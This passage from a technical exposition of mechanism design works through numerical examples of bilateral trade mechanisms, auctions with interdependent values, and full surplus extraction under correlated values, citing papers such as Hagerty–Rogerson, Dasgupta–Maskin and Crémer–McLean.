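But the direct version of the auction is only BIC, not truthful ex post. If the buyer's value is 0.9 and the seller's is 0.2, the buyer offers about 0.68, the seller asks about 0.38, and the price is about 0.53. A buyer who knew the seller's value would report 0.45 instead of 0.9, pay about 0.38 and gain about 0.15 more. Truthful reports can also prevent a profitable trade. At values of 0.5 and 0.3 there is no trade, but the buyer could get the item for 0.45 by reporting 0.55.

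Threshold prices are EPIC and give every type the same average gain as the double auction. The theorem of Gershkov and colleagues guarantees only this, since it preserves expected but not realised transfers. Here the allocation does not have to change, but the budget no longer balances at every profile.

The double auction also has other equilibria. In one, buyers who value the good at 1/2 or more offer 1/2 and all other buyers offer 0, while sellers who value it at 1/2 or less ask for 1/2 and all other sellers ask for 1. Nobody gains by changing their offer or ask. This equilibrium amounts to a fixed price of 1/2.

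If BIC and interim IR are enough and types are independent, a budget that balances on average can always be made to balance exactly. Börgers and Norman (2005) give a simple proof in *A Note on Budget Balance under Interim Participation Constraints*. One method is to make the buyer pay the seller the average payment for the buyer's report, plus the average receipt for the seller's report, minus a constant. When the budget balances on average, the buyer's payments and the seller's receipts have the same overall average, and using it as the constant leaves each type's expected transfer unchanged.

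This method can violate ex-post IR, because it can require payments even when there is no trade. Applied to the second-best thresholds, it makes a buyer with value 0.8 who meets a seller with value 0.8 pay about 0.15 without getting the good. The double auction satisfies ex-post IR, but the reduction does not guarantee it in general.

### What survives exact balance and truthfulness ex post

Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, showed that posted prices are essentially the only mechanisms that satisfy exact balance, EPIC and ex-post IR. Someone announces a price $p$ before the traders report anything, and they trade if both accept it.

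Under a truthful rule without lotteries, no money moves if there is no trade, because ex-post IR means that neither trader may pay the other. If there is a trade, neither trader's price can depend on its own report.

If the buyer and seller trade at two profiles $(v_1,c_1)$ and $(v_2,c_2)$, with $v_2\ge v_1$, then by monotonicity they also trade at $(v_2,c_1)$. There the buyer must pay the same price as at $(v_1,c_1)$, and the seller must receive the same amount as at $(v_2,c_2)$. Exact balance makes these two amounts equal, so every trade takes place at the same price $p$. Traders who both gain at $p$ must trade, because otherwise one of them could profit by misreporting. This leaves open only whether they trade when $v=p$ or $c=p$.

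Hagerty and Rogerson needed technical conditions to cover other rules, such as differentiable ones. Čopič and Ponsatí (2015), in *Optimal robust bilateral trade*, dropped these conditions and proved that every mechanism with the three properties gives the same payoffs as a posted price drawn at random. In one of their examples, trade occurs with probability $v-c$ at a price of $(v+c)/2$. Drawing a price uniformly from $[0,1]$ gives both traders the same payoffs, even though the price in the example depends on their reports.

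A posted price $p$ leads to trade with probability $p(1-p)$. When trade occurs, the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by 1/2 on average, whatever the price. Average gains are $p(1-p)/2$, which reaches its maximum of 1/8 at $p=\tfrac12$. A random price gives an average of these gains across prices, so it cannot exceed 1/8. Drawing the price uniformly gives 1/12.

The second best earned 9/64, so requiring both truthfulness ex post and exact balance reduces the gains by 1/64, or a ninth. Čopič and Ponsatí put the loss at more than half, but they compare an average over pairs with $v>c$ (9/32 for the second best) with an average over all pairs (1/8 for the posted price).

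### Efficient and balanced, but not voluntary

d’Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979), kept efficiency and exact balance by making each agent pay for the average effect of its report on the others. A buyer who reports $v$ takes the item from every seller whose value is lower, which costs the seller $v^2/2$ on average. A seller who reports $c$ keeps the item from every buyer whose value is lower, which costs the buyer $c^2/2$ on average. Each trader pays the other the harm it causes. With a fixed payment of 1/4 added, the buyer's total payment to the seller is

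$$\frac{v^2-c^2}{2}+\frac14 .$$

A buyer who reports $r$ gets the item with probability $r$. The buyer's payoff is $vr-r^2/2$ plus a constant, so it is highest at $r=v$. The same reasoning applies to the seller, so the mechanism is BIC.

But a buyer with value 0 expects to lose 1/12, as does a seller with value 1. Changing the fixed payment only shifts the loss between them, since their expected losses always sum to 1/6. With a fixed payment of 1/4, buyers worth less than about 0.41 and sellers worth more than about 0.59 would rather not take part. Traders outside these ranges can also lose at particular profiles. For example, a buyer with value 0.9 who meets a seller with value 0.95 pays about 0.20 and gets nothing.

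The mechanism would work if the traders signed before learning their own values, since each would then expect to gain 1/12.

The table sets out the five mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Average gains from trade | Budget | Truthfulness | Participation | Buyer pays / seller receives at $v=0.9$, $c=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade, threshold prices | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | average deficit of 1/6 | EPIC | ex-post IR | 0.20 / 0.90 |
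| Second-best trade, threshold prices | 9/64 ≈ 0.141 | balanced on average | EPIC | ex-post IR | 0.45 / 0.65 |
| Double auction, linear equilibrium | 9/64 ≈ 0.141 | balanced at every profile | BIC | ex-post IR | 0.53 / 0.53 |
| Posted price of 1/2 | 1/8 = 0.125 | balanced at every profile | EPIC | ex-post IR | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| d'Aspremont–Gérard-Varet | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | balanced at every profile | BIC | not even interim IR | 0.64 / 0.64 |

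### Beyond uniform values

The second best achieves 84% of the efficient gains in the uniform case, but it does worse with some other distributions. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that it achieves at least half of them for any independent distributions, and that no higher share can be guaranteed. In their worst cases, some sellers have exactly the lowest value and some buyers exactly the highest. Trade between such a pair brings in spare money, which pays for trades in which only one trader has an extreme value. Most other efficient trades do not happen.

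*From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets*, a follow-up paper, raises the guarantee to about 72% when the buyer's distribution has a monotone hazard rate. This means that the density at a value, divided by the probability of a higher value, never falls as the value rises. The uniform distribution meets this condition.

An outside subsidy helps most per dollar when it is small. Bei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets*, extend the guarantee of one half to markets with many buyers and sellers. They also calculate that a subsidy of 1% of the efficient gains raises the guarantee to 56.6%, and one of 10% raises it to about 73.5%. With uniform values, the 10% subsidy lowers the gap required for trade from 0.25 to about 0.21 and raises the share of efficient gains achieved from 84% to about 89%. Only a subsidy as large as the efficient gains guarantees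 full efficiency, and the uniform case needs exactly that much.

A posted price does not guarantee any fixed fraction of the efficient gains from trade. Suppose these gains come in equal parts from ten pairs of types, and no price lets more than one pair trade. The best price then achieves a tenth of the gains, and with more pairs it achieves less. Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026) recount in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* that this can happen when the buyer's and seller's values are independent. But if the buyer's median value is above the seller's, any price between the two medians achieves at least half of the efficient gains.

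Letting one trader name the price does better in the worst case than a posted price. With uniform values, a seller with value $c$ asks for $(1+c)/2$, and average gains are 1/8, the same as under the posted price. The seller's price depends on beliefs, although the buyer's best response does not. If a coin toss decides who makes the offer, the traders achieve at least $1/e$ (about 37%) of the efficient gains for all independent distributions, according to work that Liu, Qin and colleagues cite.

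The seller's offer can also become EPIC for both traders with threshold payments. The buyer still pays $(1+c)/2$, but the seller receives $2v-1$, the highest value at which it would still have traded. The budget again balances only on average. For example, if the buyer's value is 0.9 and the seller's is 0.2, the buyer pays 0.6 and the seller receives 0.8, a deficit of 0.2.

### Letting some money go to waste

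If the only requirement is that nobody has to add money, a mechanism doesn't need exact balance. It could charge the buyer more than it pays the seller and destroy the difference. Under BIC and interim IR, this never helps the traders. Under EPIC and ex-post IR, it never helps them if the rule uses no lottery.

Suppose a rule without lotteries trades when the buyer's value is 0.45 and the seller's is 0.1, and also when they are 0.9 and 0.55. No posted price allows both trades. By monotonicity, the rule must also trade when the buyer's value is 0.9 and the seller's is 0.1. In that case the buyer pays at most 0.45 and the seller receives at least 0.55, so the mechanism runs a deficit of at least 0.1.

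Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker show that a lottery can avoid this. Let the two original trades happen with probability 8/9, and the trade at 0.9 and 0.1 for certain. The threshold sums at that profile are

$$\underbrace{0.45\cdot\tfrac89+0.9\cdot\tfrac19}_{\text{buyer pays}}=0.5,\qquad \underbrace{0.55\cdot\tfrac89+0.1\cdot\tfrac19}_{\text{seller receives}}=0.5 .$$

The extra ninth of a trade brings in enough money to cover the deficit. Under any lottery over posted prices, the probabilities of the two original trades add up to at most 1.

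The traders do not yet benefit from this, because the entire gain from the two original trades is wasted. At 0.45 and 0.1, for instance, the buyer pays 0.4 on average and the seller receives about 0.09. Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker therefore chain many such steps, with slightly higher probabilities of trade for larger gaps. Traders two steps apart then keep more than half of the gain from trade, at many profiles that no single price could serve.

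For some independent distributions, each trader gains more than under any posted price by an arbitrarily large factor. Schwartz and Wen (2018), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*, had already found a mechanism with a budget surplus that beats every posted price, but their example uses correlated values. However, Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker prove that no EPIC and ex-post IR mechanism without a deficit guarantees any fixed share of the efficient gains, even with lotteries and waste.

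### Returning the surplus without changing incentives

Refunding a mechanism's surplus to the traders usually gives them a reason to lie if the refund depends on their reports. Odahara (2026), in *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity*, proposes that the designer publish two payment rules in advance and choose between them after the traders report, using a procedure whose odds nobody knows.

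Under the profit-seeking intermediary's rule, a buyer with value 0.9 pays 0.7 and a seller with value 0.2 receives 0.4, leaving a surplus of 0.3. One payment rule gives this surplus to the seller, so 0.7 changes hands. The other returns it to the buyer, so 0.4 changes hands. The budget balances exactly under both. A cautious buyer expects to pay 0.7 and a cautious seller expects to receive 0.4, so each faces the original threshold price and has no reason to lie.

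This does not contradict Hagerty and Rogerson, because truthfulness here depends on traders judging a mechanism by its worst outcome. A buyer who knew that the refund was likely would report a lower value, since the price under that rule is the buyer's own report minus 1/2. Odahara proves that if everyone knows the exact odds and both payment rules have a positive chance of being used, the method works only when the original mechanism already balances its budget. The method also cannot fund efficient trade, because the thresholds for efficient trade always leave a deficit.

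## An item whose value depends on what the rival knows

The cases so far assumed private values. But when two oil firms bid for the same tract of land, each would revise its estimate of the tract's value if it saw the other's geological test. Economists call such values interdependent, and they call the agent's type a signal because it is only part of the evidence about the item's value.

Suppose two bidders have independent signals $s_1$ and $s_2$, uniform on $[0,1]$. The item is worth $s_1+\tfrac12 s_2$ to bidder 1 and $s_2+\tfrac12 s_1$ to bidder 2. The bidder with the higher signal has the higher value, so the efficient rule gives that bidder the item.

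### A threshold in signals, a price in money

Bidders cannot bid their values here because they do not know them, as *An Ex-Post Efficient Auction* points out. The seller can ask for their signals instead. With signals of 0.8 and 0.4, the item is worth 1 to bidder 1 and 0.8 to bidder 2. Bidder 1 wins with any report above 0.4, so 0.4 is its threshold. It pays what the item would be worth to it if its signal were exactly 0.4, which is $0.4+0.2=0.6$, and so gains $1-0.6=0.4$.

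When bidder 1 wins, it pays $\tfrac32 s_2$ and gains $s_1-s_2$, which is positive exactly when its signal is higher. So if the rival is truthful, bidder 1 can do no better than report its own signal, and it never loses by taking part. The mechanism is therefore EPIC and ex-post IR.

Two simpler prices would give bidders a reason to misreport. If the winner paid the threshold signal itself, a bidder with signal 0.3 facing a rival with signal 0.4 would report 0.5 and pay 0.4 for an item worth 0.5. If the winner paid the rival's value, computed from both reports, a higher report would raise the price it pays. Bidder 1 would pay 0.8 after a truthful report but just over 0.6 after reporting slightly more than 0.4.

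The general formula comes from the argument used for private values. Let $w_i(s_i,s_{-i})$ be the item's worth to agent $i$, and let it never fall as $s_i$ rises. For two possible signals $a<b$, adding the two incentive inequalities gives

$$\big(w_i(b,s_{-i})-w_i(a,s_{-i})\big)\,\big(q_i(b,s_{-i})-q_i(a,s_{-i})\big)\ge 0 .$$

If a higher signal always means a higher value, the chance of winning must never fall as the signal rises. Under a deterministic rule with threshold signal $c$, the winner then pays $w_i(c,s_{-i})$, minus any utility the designer leaves the lowest type. With private values, $w_i(c,s_{-i})=c$, the ordinary threshold price.

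### If the rival lies

Suppose bidder 2's signal is 0.4 but it reports 0.7. Bidder 1 still wins with a truthful report of 0.8, but now pays $0.7+0.35=1.05$ for an item worth 1. It would have done better to report less than 0.7 and lose, so the mechanism is not DSIC. Bidder 2 loses and pays nothing whether or not it lies, so bidder 1's incentive to be truthful relies on a rival who has no strict reason to be honest.

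No other payments would make the efficient rule DSIC. Whatever bidder 2 reports, its true signal could make the item worth anything from 0.4 to 0.9 to a bidder with signal 0.4, and from 0.7 to 1.2 to a bidder with signal 0.7. A bidder with either signal might therefore value the item at 0.75 or at 0.85. For any fixed report by bidder 2, DSIC would require the reports 0.4 and 0.7 to each be optimal at both values, which is possible only if they give the same chance of winning at the same expected payment. The same applies to any two nearby signals, so a bidder's report could not affect its chance of winning.

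Chung and Ely (2019) add that auctions of this kind generally have many ex-post equilibria, most of them inefficient.

### Why robustness to beliefs leads to EPIC

DSIC rules out almost everything, so the designer might require only that the mechanism work whatever the bidders believe about one another. *Robust mechanism design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2005) studies when this requirement is equivalent to EPIC.

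Suppose the designer wants a rule whose outcome depends only on the signals. The possible bidders include one with signal 0.8 and one with signal 0.3, each certain that the rival's signal is 0.4. For the rule to be truthful, neither can gain by imitating the other. The designer cannot separate them by asking about beliefs, because their beliefs are the same. Repeating the argument for every pair of signals and every signal of the rival gives exactly the EPIC inequalities. Conversely, if truth-telling is best against each signal the rival might have, it is also best on average, whatever probabilities the bidder assigns to those signals.

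Bergemann and Morris prove the equivalence when the designer wants one particular outcome for each profile, and also when utility is linear in money and payments are unrestricted. The equivalence can fail when the budget must balance. Several sets of payments may then be acceptable at the same profile, and the designer may be able to use beliefs to choose among them.

### Bids that depend on the other bidder's value

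The direct mechanism requires the seller to know how signals determine values. Dasgupta and Maskin (2000), in *Efficient Auctions*, avoid this by asking each bidder for a schedule of bids, one for each value the item might have to the rival.

Bidder 1 has signal 0.8. If the item is worth $x$ to bidder 2, then bidder 2's signal must be $x-0.4$, so the item is worth $0.8+\tfrac12(x-0.4)=0.6+\tfrac12x$ to bidder 1. Bidder 2, with signal 0.4, submits the schedule $0.3+\tfrac12x$, where $x$ is now the item's value to bidder 1. The only pair of values that fits both schedules is the true one, 1 for bidder 1 and 0.8 for bidder 2, so bidder 1 wins.

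To set the price, the seller finds the lowest fixed bid with which bidder 1 would still have won. This is the number $p$ that equals bidder 2's bid when bidder 1 bids $p$, so $p=0.3+\tfrac12p$ and $p=0.6$, as before. The seller did not need to know the formula for values or the distribution of signals.

With two bidders, an ordinary second-price auction gives the same result. Each bids what the item would be worth if the rival had the same signal, which is 1.5 times its own signal. The bids are 1.2 and 0.6, and the winner pays 0.6. Bidder 1 bids more than the item is worth to it, but it doesn't risk overpaying, because a rival with a signal below 0.8 never bids more than the item is worth to bidder 1.

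Schedules become necessary with three bidders. In an example from Dasgupta and Maskin, the values are

$$w_1=s_1+\tfrac12s_2+\tfrac14s_3,\qquad w_2=s_2+\tfrac14s_1+\tfrac12s_3,\qquad w_3=s_3 .$$

Let $s_1=s_2=1$. If $s_3=0.8$, the item is worth 1.70 to bidder 1 and 1.65 to bidder 2. If $s_3=1.2$, it is worth 1.80 and 1.85, so bidder 2 should win. In a second-price auction, neither bidder's bid can depend on $s_3$, so the same one would bid higher in both cases. With schedules, bidder 1 wins in the first case and pays about 1.63, and bidder 2 wins in the second and pays 1.75.

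If a bidder has no idea how its value relates to the rival's, it can submit a constant bid and face roughly an ordinary second-price auction. With two bidders, a schedule needs to be right only at the point where the two values are equal. Even so, bidders must know more than they would with private values, where each needs to know only its own.

### Single crossing

All of this requires the efficient rule to be monotone, and with interdependent values it may not be. A higher signal raises a bidder's own value, but it may raise the rival's value more. The condition that excludes this is called single crossing. Whenever bidders $i$ and $j$ are tied for the highest value, $i$'s signal must have a larger effect on its own value than on $j$'s:

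$$\frac{\partial w_i}{\partial s_i}>\frac{\partial w_j}{\partial s_i}.$$

Under this condition, when bidder $i$'s signal rises past a tie, its value exceeds $j$'s, so a winner that raises its report still wins. With a share of 1/2, a unit increase in $i$'s signal raises its own value by 1 and $j$'s by 1/2, so the condition holds. Private values always satisfy it, because $i$'s signal has no effect on $j$'s value. *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers* (Feng, Niemeyer and Wu, 2023) traces versions of the condition to Crémer and McLean (1985) and Maskin (1992), as well as Dasgupta and Maskin.

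Dasgupta and Maskin use two oil drillers to show how efficiency fails without it. Oil sells for 4 a unit. Driller 1 has a fixed cost of 1 and a unit cost of 2, while driller 2 has a fixed cost of 2 and a unit cost of 1. Only driller 1 knows the amount of oil, $s$. The rights are worth $2s-1$ to driller 1 and $3s-2$ to driller 2, so driller 1 should drill a small field and driller 2 a large one.

| Amount of oil | Worth to driller 1 | Worth to driller 2 | Efficient winner |
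|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Driller 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | Driller 2 |

If the field is large, driller 1 must receive at least 2 more for reporting a large field and losing than for reporting a small field and winning. If the field is small, this difference must be at most 0.6, or driller 1 would report a large field. No payments satisfy both conditions. Relaxing EPIC to BIC does not help, because driller 2 has no private information that matters and so there is nothing to average over.

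Hernando-Veciana and Michelucci (2009), in *Second Best Efficiency and the English Auction*, study which feasible rule is best in such cases. Suppose the two amounts are equally likely. Driller 1's chance of winning must not fall as the field gets larger, so the best feasible rule always gives the rights to driller 2. Its expected surplus is 1.45, compared with 1.55 if the efficient rule were feasible.

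They show that an English auction with two bidders, in which the price rises until one bidder quits, has an equilibrium that achieves this second best. Driller 1 stays until the price reaches its value. Driller 2 then wins a small field at 0.6, losing 0.2, or a large one at 2, gaining 0.5. Its average gain is 0.15, so it never quits first. But it would have quit if it had known the field was small, so this equilibrium is neither EPIC nor ex-post IR for driller 2.

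### Maskin's example

A bidder's value may also depend more on the rival's signal than on the bidder's own. In Eric Maskin's 1992 example, the item is worth $s_i+2s_j$ to bidder $i$, so the bidder with the lower signal values it more. Gershkov and colleagues work out a version in which each signal is independently 1 or 10 with equal probability.

| | Both signals are 1 | One is 1, the other 10 | Both signals are 10 | Expected surplus |
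|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of the item | 3 to each | 21 to the low bidder, 12 to the high bidder | 30 to each | |
| Efficient rule | Coin toss | Low bidder wins | Coin toss | 150/8 = 18.75 |
| Best BIC rule | Seller keeps it | Low bidder wins with probability 3/4, high bidder with 1/4 | Coin toss | 135/8 ≈ 16.88 |
| Best EPIC rule | Coin toss | Coin toss | Coin toss | 132/8 = 16.5 |

Under the efficient rule, a bidder with a low signal wins three quarters of the time and a bidder with a high signal wins a quarter of the time. The average chance of winning falls as the signal rises, so the rule is not even Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC).

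The best BIC rule gives both types an average 3/8 chance of winning. It keeps the item when both signals are low, which loses little because the item is then worth only 3. Since the low type gives up those wins, the designer can let it win more often against a high rival, where its value exceeds the rival's by 9. Compared with a coin toss at every profile, the seller loses 0.75 on average by keeping the item and gains 1.125 from the better allocation when the signals differ.

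If a low bidder pays 7.875 and a high bidder pays 5.625, win or lose, the rule is BIC and a low bidder breaks even on average. The low bidder pays more because a low report wins more often against high rivals than a high report does, and the item is worth the most when the rival is high.

But a high bidder who learns that the rival is also high gets $\tfrac12\cdot30-5.625=9.375$ by telling the truth and $\tfrac34\cdot30-7.875=14.625$ by reporting low. Other payments cannot fix this, because against a high rival the chance of winning falls from 3/4 to 1/2 as the report rises. EPIC requires a high bidder to win against a high rival at least as often as a low bidder does, and two high bidders have only one item between them. The best EPIC rule is to toss a coin at every profile. The winner can pay its value at its own lowest signal, which is 3 against a low rival and 21 against a high one, so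 the rule is also ex-post IR.

Threshold pricing does not need single crossing. If signals are uniform on $[0,1]$, the seller can give the item to the bidder with the higher signal and charge $3s_j$. The winner gains $s_i-s_j$, so the mechanism is EPIC and ex-post IR, but the item always goes to the bidder who values it less. Hernando-Veciana and Michelucci note that the symmetric equilibrium of the English auction has the same outcome. They found no natural way to single out one of the equilibria that achieve the second best.

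### Same averages, different surplus

With interdependent values, Gershkov and colleagues can still match each type's averages, as in their theorem for private values, but they cannot always match the surplus, even when single crossing holds.

Suppose signals are uniform on $[0,1]$ and the item is worth $s_i+\alpha s_j$ to bidder $i$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Under the best BIC rule from the table above, with a signal counted as high if it is at least 1/2, each bidder's average chance of winning is 3/8, whatever its signal. An EPIC rule with these averages must make each bidder's chance, given the rival's signal, independent of its own report. The best such rule gives a bidder a 1/2 chance of winning if the rival's signal is at least 1/4, and no chance otherwise.

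| | Own signals' part of the surplus | Rivals' signals' part |
|---|---|---|
| BIC rule | 3/8 | $\tfrac{16}{32}\alpha$ |
| EPIC rule | 3/8 | $\tfrac{15}{32}\alpha$ |

The first column depends only on how often each type wins, which is the same under both rules. The second depends on which rivals a bidder beats, and averaging over rivals discards that information. Under the BIC rule, more of a bidder's wins come when the rival's signal is high. To give every type the same expected utility under the EPIC rule, the designer would have to add $\alpha/32$ of its own money.

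### When a higher signal changes nothing

The inequality that forces monotonicity has no effect between two signals that give the item the same value. Goyal and Narayanan (2021) study the consequences in *Ex-post implementation with interdependent values*, assuming that an agent's value is a convex, nondecreasing function of its own signal. The value may therefore be flat up to some level $\ell$ that depends on the others' signals, but it must rise strictly after that.

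They call a rule eventually monotone if, for every fixed profile of the others' signals, an agent with a signal above $\ell$ is at least as likely to win as it would be with any lower signal. Below $\ell$, a higher signal may lower the agent's chance of winning. They prove that payments can make a rule EPIC exactly when it is eventually monotone.

Suppose the item is worth the highest of all the signals to everyone, because each signal is the value of a possible use and the winner can choose the best one. If the rival's signal is 0.5, the item is worth 0.5 to a bidder with any signal up to 0.5. The mechanism lets the bidder win with probability 0.3 if it reports less than 0.2, 0.1 if it reports between 0.2 and 0.5, and 0.4 if it reports more, and charges 0.5 for each win. A bidder with a signal below 0.5 gains nothing from any report, so it has no reason to misreport. A bidder with signal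 0.9 gains 0.4 from each win, so it reports truthfully to get the highest chance of winning. If reports above 0.5 won with probability only 0.2, that bidder would report 0.1 instead.

In this setting the seller's interests run against the high bidder. The virtual value now multiplies the information-rent term by the effect of the agent's signal on its own value:

$$w_i-\frac{1-F(s_i)}{f(s_i)}\cdot\frac{\partial w_i}{\partial s_i}.$$

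The bidder with the lower signal doesn't affect the item's value and earns no rent, so a seller would like to sell to that bidder. With two uniform signals, this would raise 2/3 on average, but it would violate eventual monotonicity because a bidder's chance of winning would drop from 1 to 0 as its report passed the rival's. Selling the item to the bidder with the higher signal at the threshold price raises only 1/3.

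Dirk Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Stephen Morris showed in 2020 that, if the seller must sell, the best BIC and interim IR mechanism gives every bidder the same chance to buy at a posted price. With two uniform signals the price is 1/2, and even a bidder with signal 0 accepts, because the rival's signal averages 1/2. But if the signals are 0.1 and 0.2, the winner pays 0.5 for an item worth 0.2.

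Goyal and Narayanan keep the equal chances of winning and change the payments, so that the winner in effect pays the highest of the other bidders' signals. With signals of 0.1 and 0.2, the first bidder would pay 0.2 if they won and the second would pay 0.1, so neither would pay more than the item is worth. The expected revenue is still 1/2, and the mechanism is EPIC and ex-post IR.

If a bidder's own signal always affects its value, eventual monotonicity is the same as pointwise monotonicity, and Myerson's method carries over. With the share of 1/2 from the start of this section, the virtual value is $2s_i+\tfrac12s_j-1$. The bidder with the higher signal wins if its virtual value is not negative, so the reserve falls as the rival's signal rises. If the rival's signal is 0.2, a bidder needs a signal of at least 0.45 to win, and pays 0.55. Once the rival's signal is above 0.4, the reserve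 no longer matters.

### Several signals for each bidder

Suppose two bidders for a painting each have two private numbers, one for their taste for it and one for their evidence about its resale value. Each bidder's value for the painting is their own taste plus both bidders' evidence. *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1998) uses an example of this kind to show that sometimes no BIC mechanism is efficient.

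Suppose the rival has taste 0.4 and evidence 0.5, and bidder 1 has either taste 0.6 and evidence 0.2 or taste 0.2 and evidence 0.6. The painting is worth 1.3 to bidder 1 in both cases, but it is worth 1.1 to the rival in the first case and 1.5 in the second. Efficiency therefore requires bidder 1 to win in the first case and the rival to win in the second. Bidder 1 has the same preferences over chances of winning and payments in both cases, so apart from ties no mechanism can treat them differently.

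A designer can still use threshold prices by ranking bidders by the sum of their two numbers. The rival wins because its sum of 0.9 exceeds bidder 1's sum of 0.8, which is the rival's threshold. The rival pays what the painting would be worth to it if its sum were exactly 0.8, which is 0.8 plus bidder 1's evidence. In the first case it pays 1.0 for a painting worth 1.1 to it, and in the second it pays 1.4 for one worth 1.5. The rule is EPIC and ex-post IR but picks the wrong winner in the first case. Dasgupta and Maskin show that, in a broad class of problems with several signals, their auction is as efficient as the incentive conditions allow.

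Ex post truthfulness is harder to achieve when one decision affects everybody. In *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) prove that if agents have several signals each and interdependent values, then for all but exceptional value functions the only deterministic EPIC rules are those that always choose the same alternative. On the boundary between yes and no, a yes must be worth exactly its price to every agent whose report can tip the decision, and an agent's price can depend only on the others' signals. The agents' boundaries can be made to coincide when each agent has one signal, but usually not when each has several.

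Feng and colleagues give an example in which two agents, each with one signal between −1 and 1, choose between a safe option worth 0 and a risky one worth $\theta_i+\tfrac12\theta_j$ to agent $i$. Without money, every deterministic EPIC rule is constant, since the agents sometimes disagree and each one's preference depends on what the other knows. Now suppose that, if they choose the risky option, each agent receives half the other's signal, or pays half its size if it is negative. The risky option is then worth $\theta_1+\theta_2$ to each, so both want it exactly when that sum is positive, and the rule that chooses it in those cases is EPIC. With signals of 0.6 and −0.5, for example, the risky option is worth 0.35 to the first agent and −0.2 to the second before payments, and 0.1 to both after. An outsider has to supply the net payment, which is 0.05 in this case.

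The result of Jehiel and colleagues does not apply to private goods, because a losing bidder does not care who wins, which makes the value functions exceptional in their sense. Sushil Bikhchandani's *Ex post implementation* (2006) constructs non-constant EPIC mechanisms for bidders with several signals. As in the painting example, a winner pays what its value would have been had it only just won, and a loser pays nothing. For collective decisions, a weaker standard can help. *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2007) studies strategies that are optimal given only what the mechanism reveals, rather than given every signal, and shows by example that this standard can be met where EPIC cannot.

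## Bidders whose values are correlated: full extraction by side bets

In the last section, the bidders' signals were independent, but each signal affected what the item was worth to the rival. Here values are private again but correlated. A bidder who values a house highly may suspect that others do too, since they have all seen the same neighbourhood. A seller who knows how the values are correlated can make a side bet with each bidder on what the others will bid.

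Suppose two bidders each value an item at 10 or 20 with equal probability, and their values match with probability 0.8. Then both values are 10 with probability 0.4, both are 20 with probability 0.4, and they differ with probability 0.2. The higher value averages 16, and no seller can earn more than that on average if bidders must at least break even on average. A second-price auction earns the lower value, which averages 14, and the bidders keep the other 2 as information rent. A bidder with value 20 faces a rival with value 10 a fifth of the time and then gains 10, so its rent averages 2. Since one bidder on average has value 20, the total rent also averages 2.

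### A bet on the rival's report

The seller can collect this rent by adding a bet to the second-price auction. Every bidder who takes part receives 2/3 if the rival reports 10 and pays 8/3 if the rival reports 20. The average gain from the bet is

$$0.8\cdot\tfrac23-0.2\cdot\tfrac83=0\ \text{ for a low bidder},\qquad 0.2\cdot\tfrac23-0.8\cdot\tfrac83=-2\ \text{ for a high bidder.}$$

Low bidders break even on the bet, and high bidders lose exactly their rent. The seller therefore earns all 16.

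| Truthful bidder's payoff | Rival reports 10 | Rival reports 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value 10 | 0.67 | −2.67 | 0 |
| Value 20 | 10.67 | −2.67 | 0 |

Truth-telling is still a dominant strategy, because the bet only changes $h_i$, the part of the payment that a bidder's own report cannot affect. Interim IR holds with equality. Ex-post IR fails whenever the rival is high, which is half the time. When both bidders are high, the seller collects 25.33 for an item worth 20.

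### What beliefs the seller needs

Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, worked out when a seller can extract the full surplus. Each bidder has a table with one row for each of its types, listing the probabilities that type assigns to the others' types. In the example the rows are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8).

For a DSIC auction, the rows must be linearly independent, meaning that no row is a sum of multiples of the others. The seller sets one side payment for each possible profile of the others' reports, and the average payment under each row must equal that type's rent. This gives one linear equation per type, and independent rows guarantee a solution for any rents.

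For a BIC auction, it is enough that no row is a weighted average of the other rows. The seller can then design a bet for each type that breaks even under that type's beliefs and loses money under every other type's. If the stakes are large enough, no type wants a bet meant for another. Both conditions fail if values are independent, because all the rows are then the same.

Some beliefs satisfy only the weaker condition, and Crémer and McLean give an example in which a BIC auction extracts the full surplus and no DSIC auction can. To see how this happens, using different numbers, suppose bidder 1 has one of four values and the rival has one of three types, A, B or C, each of which values the item at less than 10.

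| Bidder 1's value | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

To extract everything, the seller must always sell to bidder 1. Under DSIC, bidder 1's price can then depend only on the rival's report, because otherwise bidder 1 would choose the report with the lowest price. The rows for 10 and 30 have the same sum as the rows for 20 and 40, so the types' expected prices must satisfy the same relation. Full extraction would require expected prices of 10, 20, 30 and 40, which is impossible because 10 + 30 does not equal 20 + 40.

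A BIC auction avoids the problem by attaching a different bet to each report. For example, a bidder who reports 10 could pay 90 more if the rival is A or B and receive 60 if it is C. A bidder whose value is 10 would break even on this bet on average. One whose value is 20 or 40 would lose 30 on average, and one whose value is 30 would lose 60. Each of these losses is at least as large as what the bidder would save by reporting 10. Similar bets work for the other three reports.

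### Why sellers do not do this

Real sellers don't extract everything. Preston McAfee and Philip Reny, who extended the result to continuous types in 1992, wrote that such findings "cast doubt on the value of the current mechanism design paradigm". One reason for doubt is that the bets become very large when correlation is weak. If the two bidders' values match with probability 0.51 instead of 0.8, the seller must pay each bidder 120 when the rival's value is low and charge 125 when it is high, to collect a rent of 4.9. In theory the seller then earns the full surplus of 17.45. If the probability is 0.5, the best auction earns 15 of a possible 17.5.

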